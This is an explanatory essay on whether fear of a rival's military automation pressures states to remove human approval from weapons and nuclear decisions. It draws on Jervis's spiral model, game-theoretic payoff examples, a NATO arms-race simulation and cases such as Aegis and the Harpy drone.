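# Fear of a rival's military AI and the pressure to automate in return

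## What does it mean to hand a military decision to a machine?

Armed forces now let software take part in decisions that officers once made alone, such as spotting an attack, picking out a target and sometimes firing. If a rival lets its machines decide, and machines decide faster, a state that waits for its own people may lose, so it may feel pushed to automate further even if it doesn't want to. In May 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if "our competitors go to Terminators" while American machines still only help people, and the Terminators turn out to be "able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad". Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, called this the Terminator dilemma in *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War* (2018).

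The words "even if they're bad" are important because Work was asking whether a worse decision-maker could force a better one aside merely by being faster. A government can act only on what it believes about a rival's machines, so a mistaken belief might have as much effect as a true one.

Delegation means giving a machine, or a lower commander, authority to take a decision that a senior human would otherwise take. Deputy Secretary Work used the word in much this way. *Work: Great-Power Competition Aims for Deterrence, Not War* (Pellerin, 2016) quotes him as saying that autonomy only means deciding to "delegate authority to an unmanned system". *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, a speech he gave in Brussels that spring, explains the idea through cars. Cruise control has authority over speed, while a reversing alarm has authority only to warn. A self-parking car has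 authority to steer itself into the space once the driver presses the button. Drivers gave up these powers one at a time, so it makes little sense to ask whether a car is autonomous without specifying the task.

### From detection to launch

Military decisions come apart in the same way. Roughly in order of how much rides on them, a state can delegate:

- Detecting that something is there, as when a radar or satellite reading sets off an alarm.
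- Identifying it. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017, used neural networks to recognise and classify targets in battlefield data, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*.
- Recommending what to do about it. Software that gathers, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides is a decision-support system. Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which draw on satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage to help find targets, are of this kind.
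- Firing a defensive interceptor at something already on its way.
- Choosing what, or whom, to attack.
- Ordering the use of nuclear weapons.

Writers on the subject describe the human as in, on, or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, nothing fires until a person approves that particular action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts without any human involvement once it is running.

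Anduril's Altius drones only just keep a human in the loop. They can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups, and the company has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop". But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

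The standard example of a human on the loop is Aegis, the air and missile defence system on US Navy warships. Once the crew switches on its automatic mode, it can detect incoming missiles and shoot them down without further approval. Scharre counts at least 30 countries with supervised defensive weapons of this kind. These weapons do go wrong, as when land-based Patriot batteries hit friendly forces in 2003. But the crew is on site, and as Scharre told the U.S. Army, people can take back control of a Patriot or an Aegis very quickly after an accident.

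Nobody can do that with the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s. It circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. That arguably meets the Pentagon's own definition of an autonomous weapon, one that can "select and engage targets" without further operator input once activated. Israel sold the Harpy to India, Turkey, South Korea and China, and China reportedly built its own version. Weapons have therefore been able to attack without a human in the loop for decades, without anything a researcher today would call advanced AI, as long as the kind of target was very narrow.

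Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the sensors, links, people and procedures by which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, Scharre said that nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and must never go off otherwise. He also said that some of the work in nuclear operations is already automated. The phrase "AI in nuclear command" could refer either to software that cleans up a radar picture or to software that orders a launch, which is a very different use.

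How quickly a government must decide depends largely on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government that is sure of this ability can give people time to think. The United States and Russia have both built their arsenals to survive a first strike, but they could still lose a great deal in a large one, which is why launch on warning (firing after sensors report an attack but before it lands) has any appeal.

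### When approval is only a formality

Work insisted in Brussels that humans would always make the decisions on lethal force, "period". He then described a ship or base with 60 missiles coming at it and said no human could sort them out. "The human will make the decision, but the machine protects," he said.

If the missiles arrive over two minutes, an officer who wanted to approve every shot would have two seconds for each. The human decision comes earlier, when somebody switches on the automatic mode, and it is about a type of situation rather than a particular shot. This seems fine for a ship shooting at missiles. For a system that picks out vehicles in a town, saying "a human decided" would overstate the human's role.

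Besides more time, a person who approves a target needs some way to find out that the machine is wrong. When a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in September 1983, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, could call the crews of separate early-warning radars, who saw nothing. Without the radars, he could still have refused to believe the alarm, but he would have had only his own reasoning to rely on. An analyst who receives a ranked list of targets, with evidence already processed by the software that ranked them, is in that weaker position every day. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, makes this worse. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that merely placing a person in front of the machine creates a false sense of security.

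Kahn does not conclude that people should intervene more. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches because the flight computer flies the launch better and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. That is a good argument for some delegation, but engineers know the physics of a launch, and no enemy is trying to fool the computer.

American policy leaves room for both cases. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although senior officers often talk as if it did. In 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum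 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The flexible wording may well be sensible policy, but a Chinese or Russian officer who reads the directive closely will not learn whether a given American weapon needs human approval before it attacks.

### What a rival can see

Analysts can count missile silos in satellite photographs. Whether a missile can fire without approval depends on software and orders, which its owner can change quickly with nothing visible from outside. Scharre made the general point in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that a government can see that its neighbour has three times as many aircraft, but has no comparable way, short of fighting, to tell whose swarming algorithm is better.

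Capturing a weapon would not settle whether it is autonomous. According to Just Security's discussion of the Altius, autonomy depends partly on the choice to let a weapon act alone, which leaves no trace in the airframe. Even use in combat can leave the question open. A 2021 United Nations report described Libyan government forces using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts interpreted this as a fully autonomous attack, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes that.

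International forums also have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and there is no accepted benchmark for deciding whether a particular weapon is fully autonomous (*Meaningful Human Command*, 2026). According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the decision increasingly happens in software that merges sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once, so inspecting a drone would not show how the decision is made. Checks built into the chips may one day help, but *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that a state could stop such checks, and break its promises, at any moment.

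That leaves doctrine, speeches and exercises as evidence. *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015) shows unusually clearly how one official reasoned from such evidence. Work pointed to China's heavy investment in robotics and to a Soviet plan for a completely automated system for finding and striking targets. He also cited Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian general staff, who had said that a fully robotic unit "capable of independently conducting military operations" might soon be possible. Work supposed that authoritarian governments distrust their own people and so "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions".

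These concerns aren't silly, but none of them comes from observing a machine with authority to kill. Gerasimov was talking about a possibility, and Work called his own point about authoritarian governments a hypothesis. Russians can draw similar inferences from American documents. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) has a headline that means the Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets in future wars. The underlying news, from Bloomberg, is that revised US targeting doctrine foresees a more important role for AI in the process. Life.ru is a tabloid, but the general staff has to interpret the same kind of document.

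States deliberately add to the uncertainty about their capabilities. "We will reveal to deter and conceal for warfighting advantage," Work said in 2015, adding that he wanted competitors to wonder what was behind the curtain. Those competitors may well overestimate what is being concealed.

### The claim in four links

The claim that states automate because they fear a rival's automation depends on four steps, all of which must hold. The two states here are A and B.

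1. A believes that B has delegated a military decision to machines.
2. A concludes that leaving the decision with people puts A at a disadvantage.
3. A delegates the decision too.
4. B sees this, or suspects it, and does likewise.

The pressure to automate in return resembles a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. But governments have several reasons to fear each other, and Work's 2015 speech contains three. Russia's annexation of Crimea and intimidation of the Baltic states prompted a fear about intentions. Russian and Chinese guided missiles were coming to match America's, which prompted a fear about the capability to strike. Only the third, about robotic units, is a fear of a rival's automation. A navy that automates its air defences because missiles have become faster is responding to the missiles, and would do the same even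 if a person had approved every launch.

Officials in A who want money for robots have a motive to exaggerate B's, so internal intelligence estimates would be better evidence of what A believes than speeches. If those estimates described B's commanders as keeping tight personal control, A would lack the belief that starts the spiral. Public claims can be firm even when the evidence for them is weak. CSIS urges the United States to experiment with autonomy now because Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". In the same analysis, CSIS says that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U. Much of what outsiders know about the V2U comes from Ukrainian intelligence.

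A may believe that B has automated without feeling at a disadvantage, since fast, bad decisions may waste B's missiles or hit B's own troops. Trials in which A's forces lost because they waited for human approval would support this second link, between believing B has automated and feeling at a disadvantage. Trials in which A's forces did just as well by protecting their communications or spreading out would refute it. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, had no doubt about the disadvantage in August 2016. He said that others would automate, that they would be less constrained, and that "we're going to have a fundamental disadvantage if we don't".

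Whether A then delegates is the hardest part to establish, and American statements from those years are evidence against the claim that it does. Work would hand over authority only for tasks that require faster-than-human reactions, such as cyber and electronic warfare. In July 2017, General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted "a raucous debate" about taking humans out of lethal decisions and wanted to keep them in. The fear existed, but the stated policy did not follow it. To support the third link, a researcher would need to find a particular decision that passed from a person to a machine after the belief had formed and because of it. Buying more drones or decision-support software would not count.

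Other motives would also have to be ruled out. Scharre gives two reasons for taking the human out of the loop, speed and the loss of communications, and the second has nothing to do with how the enemy makes decisions. Jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone whether or not the jammer has AI. Saving labour is another motive, since by CSIS's figures a single small attack drone in Ukraine requires three to six people.

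The best evidence that B is responding to A would be dated planning papers in which B's officers give A's delegation as the reason for their own. If B had been automating on its own schedule all along, both countries would still become more automated each year, just as they would in a spiral, but neither would be pushing the other. B may also automate in response to a change A never made, if A keeps its people in the loop but B cannot see that it does.

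## How could a belief about a rival start a spiral of automation?

A government can feel threatened by a rival that has no wish to fight. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma, and a year later the historian Herbert Butterfield described a very similar problem, which he called Hobbesian fear. Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their suspicion of each other, but Herz thought two adversaries could come to see the fear behind each other's hostile behaviour.

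The American political scientist Robert Jervis built on both in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), where he set out the spiral model, the theory that mutual fear drives states that want only security into hostility or arms racing. Much of the trouble arises because a government knows that its own weapons are for defence and mistakenly assumes that its rival knows this too. When the rival objects, or arms in turn, the government concludes that the rival must have hostile intentions.

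*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives an example from the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, said any nation that felt the treaty was aimed at it should remember the Biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Senator Tom Connally agreed and compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. By their reasoning, a Soviet complaint about the treaty could only be evidence of Soviet guilt.

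Automation seems to invite the same mistake. American officers who let a ship's computer fire its interceptors know they did it because of the missiles. If Chinese officers then automate something of their own, Americans who think their own motive is obvious will look for a sinister one in China. They can find one in Robert Work's hypothesis that authoritarian governments naturally drift towards total automation. Because this hypothesis attributes China's automation to the nature of its government, Americans can accept it without asking whether their own automation contributed.

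There are psychological reasons to expect such a spiral. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout on Jervis's 1976 book, governments tend to believe that circumstances forced them to act aggressively, and that the other side understands this. Patriotic schoolbooks add to the problem by leaving out the harm a country has done to its neighbours.

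Fear can also narrow the options that officials consider. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson, writing for the British army, considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and he favoured building. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the case in which neither built. Frank Kendall's warning about the danger of not automating also leaves out the case in which both sides hold back. Kendall may have thought joint restraint was hopeless, but he would have needed to argue for that.

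### When restraint invites attack

All of this assumes that the rival wants to be left alone. In the opposing theory, the deterrence model, conflict comes from aggressors who doubt the other side's strength or resolve. An aggressor that wins a concession thinks its threats worked, so it demands more and doesn't believe its victim's warning when the victim finally intends to fight.

Jervis took this seriously. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited a nervous Germany content with its borders, but Jervis writes that with the Germany they faced, it "helped destroy Europe". *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) notes that Hitler signed a naval agreement in 1935 limiting his fleet to 35% of Britain's, with no intention of keeping to it. In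 1940 Goebbels boasted that Germany's enemies had left it alone while it was weak.

Suppose B really does want to attack A, and A's officers take a minute to approve each interception. B could plan its attack to exploit that delay. B might also propose that both sides keep humans in control, since the agreement would bind A while B trained its machines in secret. A government that had read only about spirals would leave itself open to both tactics.

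Under the deterrence model, though, A needs to make sure that an attack would fail or leave the attacker worse off. It might manage that without automating, by adding interceptors or putting missiles on submarines. Even against a determined aggressor, A needs a separate reason to think that human approval is the weak point in its defences.

To tell which model applies, A can ask the questions that the MIT handout suggests. One is whether the other state is an aggressor and whether it sees itself as one, since a state that sincerely believes it is the victim will react badly to threats. Another is whether a concession would let the other side take what it couldn't take before. For autonomy, the answer depends on how long a lead lasts. Holding back would be a small risk if A could catch up in a week by switching on software it had already tested, but a large one if B could use a year's head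 start to win a war.

### Offence, defence and who decides

According to Jervis, two things determine how severe the security dilemma is. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the enemy's army and take its land than to defend one's own. A state can then rarely wait for clear evidence about its rival, because it may have lost by the time the evidence arrives. When defence has the advantage, a state can answer its rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival can respond with one smaller still, and the race gradually ends.

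Beliefs can drive a spiral as much as facts can. Before 1914, European leaders thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly, so they rushed to mobilise. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead.

Automation could favour either offence or defence. Software that helps a ship shoot down missiles strengthens the defence, while software that coordinates a surprise attack by hundreds of drones strengthens the offence. Whether deciding faster helps at all depends on the battle. Nobody can stop a large nuclear attack, but Jervis treats a secure second-strike capability as equivalent to a defensive advantage, because the attacker would be destroyed in turn. A state with safe missile submarines therefore has no military need to match a rival's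 automation quickly. It would have one if the rival could find the submarines, but it would then be afraid of the rival's ability to strike them, whether people or software found them.

It also matters whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, peaceful states can recognise each other by the weapons they buy, and they get some warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat who worked on disarmament between the world wars, thought the distinction useless, saying that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at".

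Jervis thought that was too pessimistic. Forts can't be used to invade. Weapons that depend on surprise, or that are especially good at breaking down defences, are mostly useful to attackers. But some weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive because they have to wait for the enemy's planes to arrive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

By Jervis's test, the Harpy drone looks offensive because it destroys the radars that protect a country from air attack, while a fixed missile battery with an automatic mode looks defensive. Software is harder to classify, because a program that recognises vehicles could help defend a border or cross one. Even if A could classify every system correctly, it still would not know whether a person must approve each strike, which Jervis had no reason to consider in 1978.

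Jervis calls a world "doubly dangerous" when offence has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Drone warfare could plausibly come to meet both conditions. Submarine-based nuclear forces are much closer to the safe end of his scale, so conclusions about one don't automatically apply to the other.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) was one of the earlier attempts to apply these ideas to AI. Meserole argued that a new technology makes states unsure how a rival will use it and how powerful it will become. In the 1930s every major power knew roughly what aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but nobody knew how they would be used together until Germany invaded Poland and France. Meserole therefore wanted militaries to demonstrate their new tactics in public, as the Chinese navy had done with more than 50 drones. That should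 reduce uncertainty about tactics, but not about delegation.

### What A should do, in numbers

The argument so far has relied on words like "fear" and "doubt". An illustrative example shows how much doubt it takes. A and B each choose whether to keep human control or to automate, without knowing what the other will choose. These are A's payoffs, with higher numbers better for A:

| | B keeps human control | B automates |
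|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human control** | 4 | 0 |
| **A automates** | 3 | 1 |

A most wants both sides to keep people in charge, but if B automates, A would rather automate too than be the only slow side. If B's payoffs are similar, this is an assurance game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will abandon it if it doubts that the other will hold back. Jervis calls it the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters trying to trap a stag. They all eat well if they work together, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest go hungry.

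Suppose A believes B will automate with probability *p*. Keeping human control is worth 4(1 − *p*) + 0*p*, or 4 − 4*p*, to A. Automating is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 3 − 2*p*. Keeping control is therefore at least as good as automating when *p* is 1/2 or less. If A puts the chance at 60%, it automates, even if B had no plans to and A would have preferred that neither did.

If being the slow side is worth −2 instead of 0, keeping control is worth 4 − 6*p*, and A's limit falls to 1/4. A now automates at a level of doubt that it would previously have tolerated, even though it is no more suspicious of B and B has done nothing new.

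Jervis thought that the harm a state would suffer if exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. He illustrated this with the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, while supporters believed that "catastrophe becomes all but certain" in that case. The two camps could have disagreed about the programme even if they had agreed completely about what Soviet scientists were doing.

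A different change to the table makes beliefs irrelevant. The slow side's payoff goes back to 0, but A now gets 5 from automating alone instead of 3. A's expected payoff from automating is then 5 − 4*p*, always one more than the 4 − 4*p* from keeping control, so A automates whatever it thinks of B. If B is in the same position, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 4. Reassurance can't help, because A wasn't automating out of doubt. An enforceable agreement could help, and Jervis adds that cooperation is also possible if the two sides expect to keep dealing with each other indefinitely.

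Which game real governments are playing depends on whether A would still automate if it were certain that B would not. Public statements rarely make this clear. Work's question about how to respond if competitors "go to Terminators" sounds like an assurance game. But he was also promoting a strategy to win back a military lead, which sounds more like the aim of a government that would want to be the only one to automate.

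Fear of B's machines could also have no effect on A's choice. Suppose two automated forces facing each other might start a war that neither government ordered, so that A values that outcome at −1 instead of the 1 in the original table. Automating is then worth 3 − 4*p* to A and keeping people in charge is worth 4 − 4*p*, so A keeps people in charge even if it is sure that B will automate. The spiral therefore requires governments to prefer being one of two fast sides to being the only slow one, which isn't obvious, at least for nuclear weapons. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) reaches a related result in a bargaining game. Aggression by one state encourages aggression by the other when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage, but otherwise it makes the other state more inclined to hold back.

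### Fear of the other side's fear

In the table, A's estimate of *p* is simply assumed. But B is also estimating what A will do, and A knows it. When an armed householder meets an armed burglar, both may prefer not to shoot. Each may still shoot for fear that the other, who is afraid of the same thing, might shoot him.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could really increase each other's fear like this. The book chapter that grew out of the paper, *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1980), examines the question with a game in which each side gets 1 if there is peace, 0.5 if it attacks by surprise, 0 if both attack and −0.5 if the other side surprises it. Each side also has some chance of attacking anyway, through madness or accident, and both sides know exactly what that chance is.

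If the chance is 20% for each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both wait. If it is 80%, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. Both sides switch from waiting to attacking at 50%. Above that, war is certain. Below it, fear of the other side's fear doesn't gradually increase a small risk, because both sides can see that the danger is too small to make either strike first.

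The fear grows if people shoot from nervousness instead of calculation. The householder's fright makes him a little more likely to fire, the burglar notices and becomes more frightened, and so on. Two warning systems, each programmed to raise its readiness when the other does, would behave much more like this nervous pair than like a pair acting on calculation, even though machines might seem immune to nerves.

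Schelling also noticed that a state can gain by becoming worse at surprise attack, or by paying to improve its enemy's alarm system. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. According to Jervis, American analysts argued similarly around 1960 that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better.

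### How restraint can unravel

Unlike Schelling's players, governments usually don't know how dangerous their rival is. Baliga and Sjöström show that this uncertainty alone can bring back the slow build-up of fear, even among rational players.

As another illustration, suppose A doesn't know what sort of government it faces in B. A thinks there is a 5% chance that B would automate whatever it expected A to do. Otherwise, B has a limit like the 1/2 and 1/4 above, and automates only if it thinks the chance that A will automate is higher than that limit. A considers all limits between 0 and 0.4 equally likely. B thinks the same about A, and both know all this.

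Everyone can expect at least 5% of governments to automate. Governments with limits below 5% won't accept that risk, so they automate too, which brings the share to 17%. Governments with limits below 17% then automate as well, and the share reaches 45%. Nobody's limit is above 40%, so everybody else then automates. 95% of these governments would have kept people in charge if they had been sure that their rival would.

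If the limits run from 0.2 to 0.4 instead, the share stays at 5%, because a 5% risk is below every limit. There are as many determined automators as before, but no easily frightened governments to spread the fear.

Baliga and Sjöström give the exact condition under which every government builds a new weapon. In their game, each government has a private cost *c* of building, and it loses *d* if it goes without while its rival builds. The condition is that *F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share of governments whose cost is *c* or less. Because being ahead brings only a small gain, a government builds once it thinks the chance of its rival building is above a limit of roughly *c*/*d*. The condition therefore requires that, for any limit *x*, at least a share *x* of governments have a limit of *x* or lower. If limits are spread from 0 to 0.4, about 29% of governments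 are at or below 0.1, more than the 10% required, so the condition holds at that point. If limits start at 0.2, only 5% are at or below 0.1, and the condition fails.

The second group of governments isn't entirely safe either. Suppose a false report convinces both sides that the share automating is 30%. Governments with limits between 0.2 and 0.3 then automate, the share jumps to about 53%, and all the others follow. If the report had suggested only 20%, the share would have fallen back to 5%. A false belief about a rival can therefore make itself true, but only if it puts the share above the tipping point of 24%.

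These results depend on governments following long chains of reasoning about each other and deciding once, at the same time. Real governments are slower and less consistent, which could stop the spiral or make it worse. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that they can't settle the argument between the spiral and deterrence models, because they assume from the start that mutual distrust is the problem.

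One encouraging side result is that the unravelling requires each side to be unsure of the other's preferences. If everyone knows A's preferences, restraint is possible again as long as determined automators are rare, even though B's preferences are still secret.

### What talk and costly signals can change

Baliga and Sjöström find that talk between rival governments can be useful, although every government has a reason to sound friendly, because even one that is about to automate wants its rival to hold back. The most peaceful governments and the most aggressive ones both send a friendly message. Those in between, which mainly want to match what the other side does, send a hostile one.

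If both messages are hostile, neither side arms, because each has learned that the other isn't an aggressor. If one message is hostile and one is friendly, both arm. If both are friendly, peaceful governments don't arm and accept the risk that they have met one of the occasional aggressors who pose as friendly. The in-between governments, through whom fear of a few aggressors had spread to everyone else, are no longer in the friendly group because they send hostile messages. When aggressors are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from one to almost zero.

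Foreign ministries seem unlikely to settle on this code, and no such code helps in a prisoner's dilemma. Baliga and Sjöström also point out that talk doesn't fix a faulty warning system, since a sincere government can still receive a false alarm. Still, the result shows that diplomacy without enforcement can help in principle.

Jervis attributed spirals partly to leaders who don't understand them, but the states in Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) understand them fully. Some are greedy and others only want security, and each learns about the other by watching whether it arms. If greedy states are rare enough, the others have no reason to arm. The model has only these two types, so there are no intermediate types through which fear could spread.

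In this sort of theory, states learn from costly signals, which are steps that a peaceful state would take but that would usually require too great a sacrifice from a greedy one. Suppose B thinks there is a 40% chance that A is greedy (the numbers are again illustrative). A then gives up a useful automated weapon, which 80% of peaceful states would do but only 20% of greedy ones. B should now lower its estimate to about 14%. If a greedy A automates and a peaceful one doesn't, this is below even the stricter limit of 1/4. A speech that both kinds of state were equally likely to give would leave B's estimate at 40%.

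*Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that to prove its motives are peaceful, a state must often make itself more vulnerable to an aggressor. To convince B, the state would have to give up a weapon that matters, and B would have to be able to see that the weapon was gone.

### Simulated arms races

Wilmes and van Waas, researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute with a large defence division, tried to simulate a race in autonomous weapons. *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (2024), published by NATO, adapts an older model of the Soviet-American nuclear race. It has two fictional countries, a leading power with a large economy and better technology, and a rising power whose economy grows faster. Each decides how many autonomous systems it wants based on what it thinks the other has, and it may misjudge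 this by around 25%. The researchers represent the leading power's stricter ethical standards by having it use more people per system and train them longer.

The simulation was run 5,000 times, each time covering 30 years under different assumptions. An arms race was defined as a rise of more than half in a country's defence spending within five years. This happened in about 40% of the runs, although the abstract says "most". Around four in five of the races involved both countries. Races were more common when the countries reacted quickly to each other, and larger errors in judging the rival's forces increased the urge to build, which broadly fits the spiral model.

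The researchers then tried out some policies:

| Policy | Runs with an arms race | Races the leading power wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% |
| Both cap autonomy | 29% | 12% |
| Leading power obstructs its rival | 10% | 87% |

The cap lets a machine carry out its own suggestion only after a human approves it. The cap made races rarer, but Wilmes (2023) explains in *Modelling a Race for Autonomy*, the thesis behind the NATO paper, that countries that couldn't compete on quality built more machines instead, which suited the rising power. Races disappeared when both countries used obstruction, such as blocking chip exports, spreading damaging stories or luring away scientists.

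That last result deserves very little weight. Wilmes and van Waas left out diplomacy, trade and war, and they gave obstruction no downside. A real government whose chip supply had been cut off and whose scientists kept leaving would probably conclude that its rival was hostile, which is how spirals are supposed to start. They also didn't test whether it matters if the weapons are offensive or defensive, so the simulation provides no evidence about Jervis's two variables. The figure of 40% of runs doesn't mean a 40% chance of an arms race, because the researchers chose the ranges of the assumptions and some combinations are much less realistic than others.

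A more basic problem for the claim about automation is that Wilmes and van Waas built each country to respond to the other's forces, so their responses in the model are not evidence that real countries would respond the same way. The modeled countries compete mostly on spending and numbers of machines. The underlying AI improves at the same rate whatever the rival does, and even in the runs with the most extreme spending, no government takes a person out of the loop because it believes its rival already has.

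## When does a faster rival give a state good reason to automate?

Unlike the countries in that simulation, a real government could look at a rival's faster machines and decide that its own people are quick enough. The argument that they aren't has four premises:

1. Machines shorten the time between noticing something and acting on it.
2. The side that acts sooner gains an advantage that matters.
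3. A is slower because its people must approve each action.
4. Nothing else A could do would make up for the delay.

If all four are true, A has to take its people out of the decision.

Officers often explain the advantage of speed with the OODA loop ("observe, orient, decide, act"). A side that gets through the loop sooner changes the situation before its enemy has finished responding to the old one. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to protect human control over lethal decisions, but it accepts in its 2026 paper on the subject that the faster side has a structural advantage.

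But software can also speed up observing and orienting, not just deciding, so A could become faster without removing anyone. Suppose a warning gives A ten minutes, and analysts need six of them to work out what the radar has seen. If software does this in one minute, the commander has nine minutes left instead of four. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that recognizing a missile launch faster could give leaders more time in this way. On this view, A needs to remove people only if the decision itself takes too long, which depends on the task.

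### Where people are too slow

Suppose a ship detects a missile 30 kilometres away, skimming the sea at 700 metres a second. The crew has 43 seconds to stop it, including the interceptor's flight time. An officer who takes ten seconds over each shot can deal with one or two missiles but not with twelve at once. Decoys and jamming help, but the ship can't get out of the way, and a single missile that gets through may sink it.

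All four premises hold here, and even people who worry about autonomous weapons tend to agree. ARI, for example, wants a law that gives a human at least five seconds to decide before a machine attacks anyone, but it would exempt time-critical defences.

B's automation adds to the pressure on the ship only if it makes the attack itself harder to stop, for instance by letting missiles coordinate to arrive together. The speed argument is very strong for ships, but it mostly doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine makes B's decisions.

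In cyber defence, the case for automating depends much more on whether the rival has automated. Suppose the number of computers infected by a hostile program doubles every minute. If an analyst takes ten minutes to approve disconnecting the first one, 1,024 will be infected by then. Software that acts within a minute might limit the damage to two. Defenders have time to think when a human intruder is typing commands and stopping to think, but not when a program tries another route as soon as it is blocked. A state that automated its defences against such a program would be doing so because its rival had automated the attack.

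Cutting a network off from the internet doesn't solve the problem. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) cite the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, which got into systems without an internet connection. Mistakes also do fairly little harm, since staff can reconnect a computer that the software wrongly disconnected. But this only supports automating the disconnection. An automatic counterattack might hit a hospital whose computers the intruder had hijacked, and A would usually lose little by waiting an hour to check.

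### Why nuclear retaliation is different

B's automation doesn't shorten the roughly half an hour an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. And if A has missiles on submarines that B can't find, A can retaliate the next day, so it hardly matters that A's people are slow.

Horowitz expects states to take fewer dangerous risks with AI the more confident they are in their second-strike capability. He offers this as an untested prediction, but a few facts fit it. Senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about putting AI into the core of nuclear operations. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then ran the US Air Force's nuclear forces, said of the new B-21 bomber that he liked "the man in the loop". Russia, which considers its conventional forces weaker than America's, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers.

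AI could still give B a new ability to strike by finding A's missiles, but Horowitz thinks this is harder than it sounds. Suppose a mobile launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour and B's missile takes 15 minutes to arrive. By then, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres, so B would have to keep tracking it and redirect the missile in flight. If B had an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, it would have only an 8% chance of destroying them all. At sea, tracking drones would need to be quiet, run for a long time on small batteries and communicate through water.

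Horowitz adds that the danger would grow if AI and these other technologies improved faster than most experts expect. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the political scientist James Fearon's view that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome the countermeasures available to nuclear states. They also warn that a groundless fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

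The speed of a conventional war could also affect nuclear decisions. Horowitz's 2019 article "When Speed Kills" examined two features of autonomous weapons, faster operations and less human control, according to GovAI's summary of his talk on it, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. He worried, as he did again in 2026, that a government might expect to lose a machine-speed war before it could think properly about nuclear weapons, and might therefore adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation (giving lower commanders advance authority to use the weapons).

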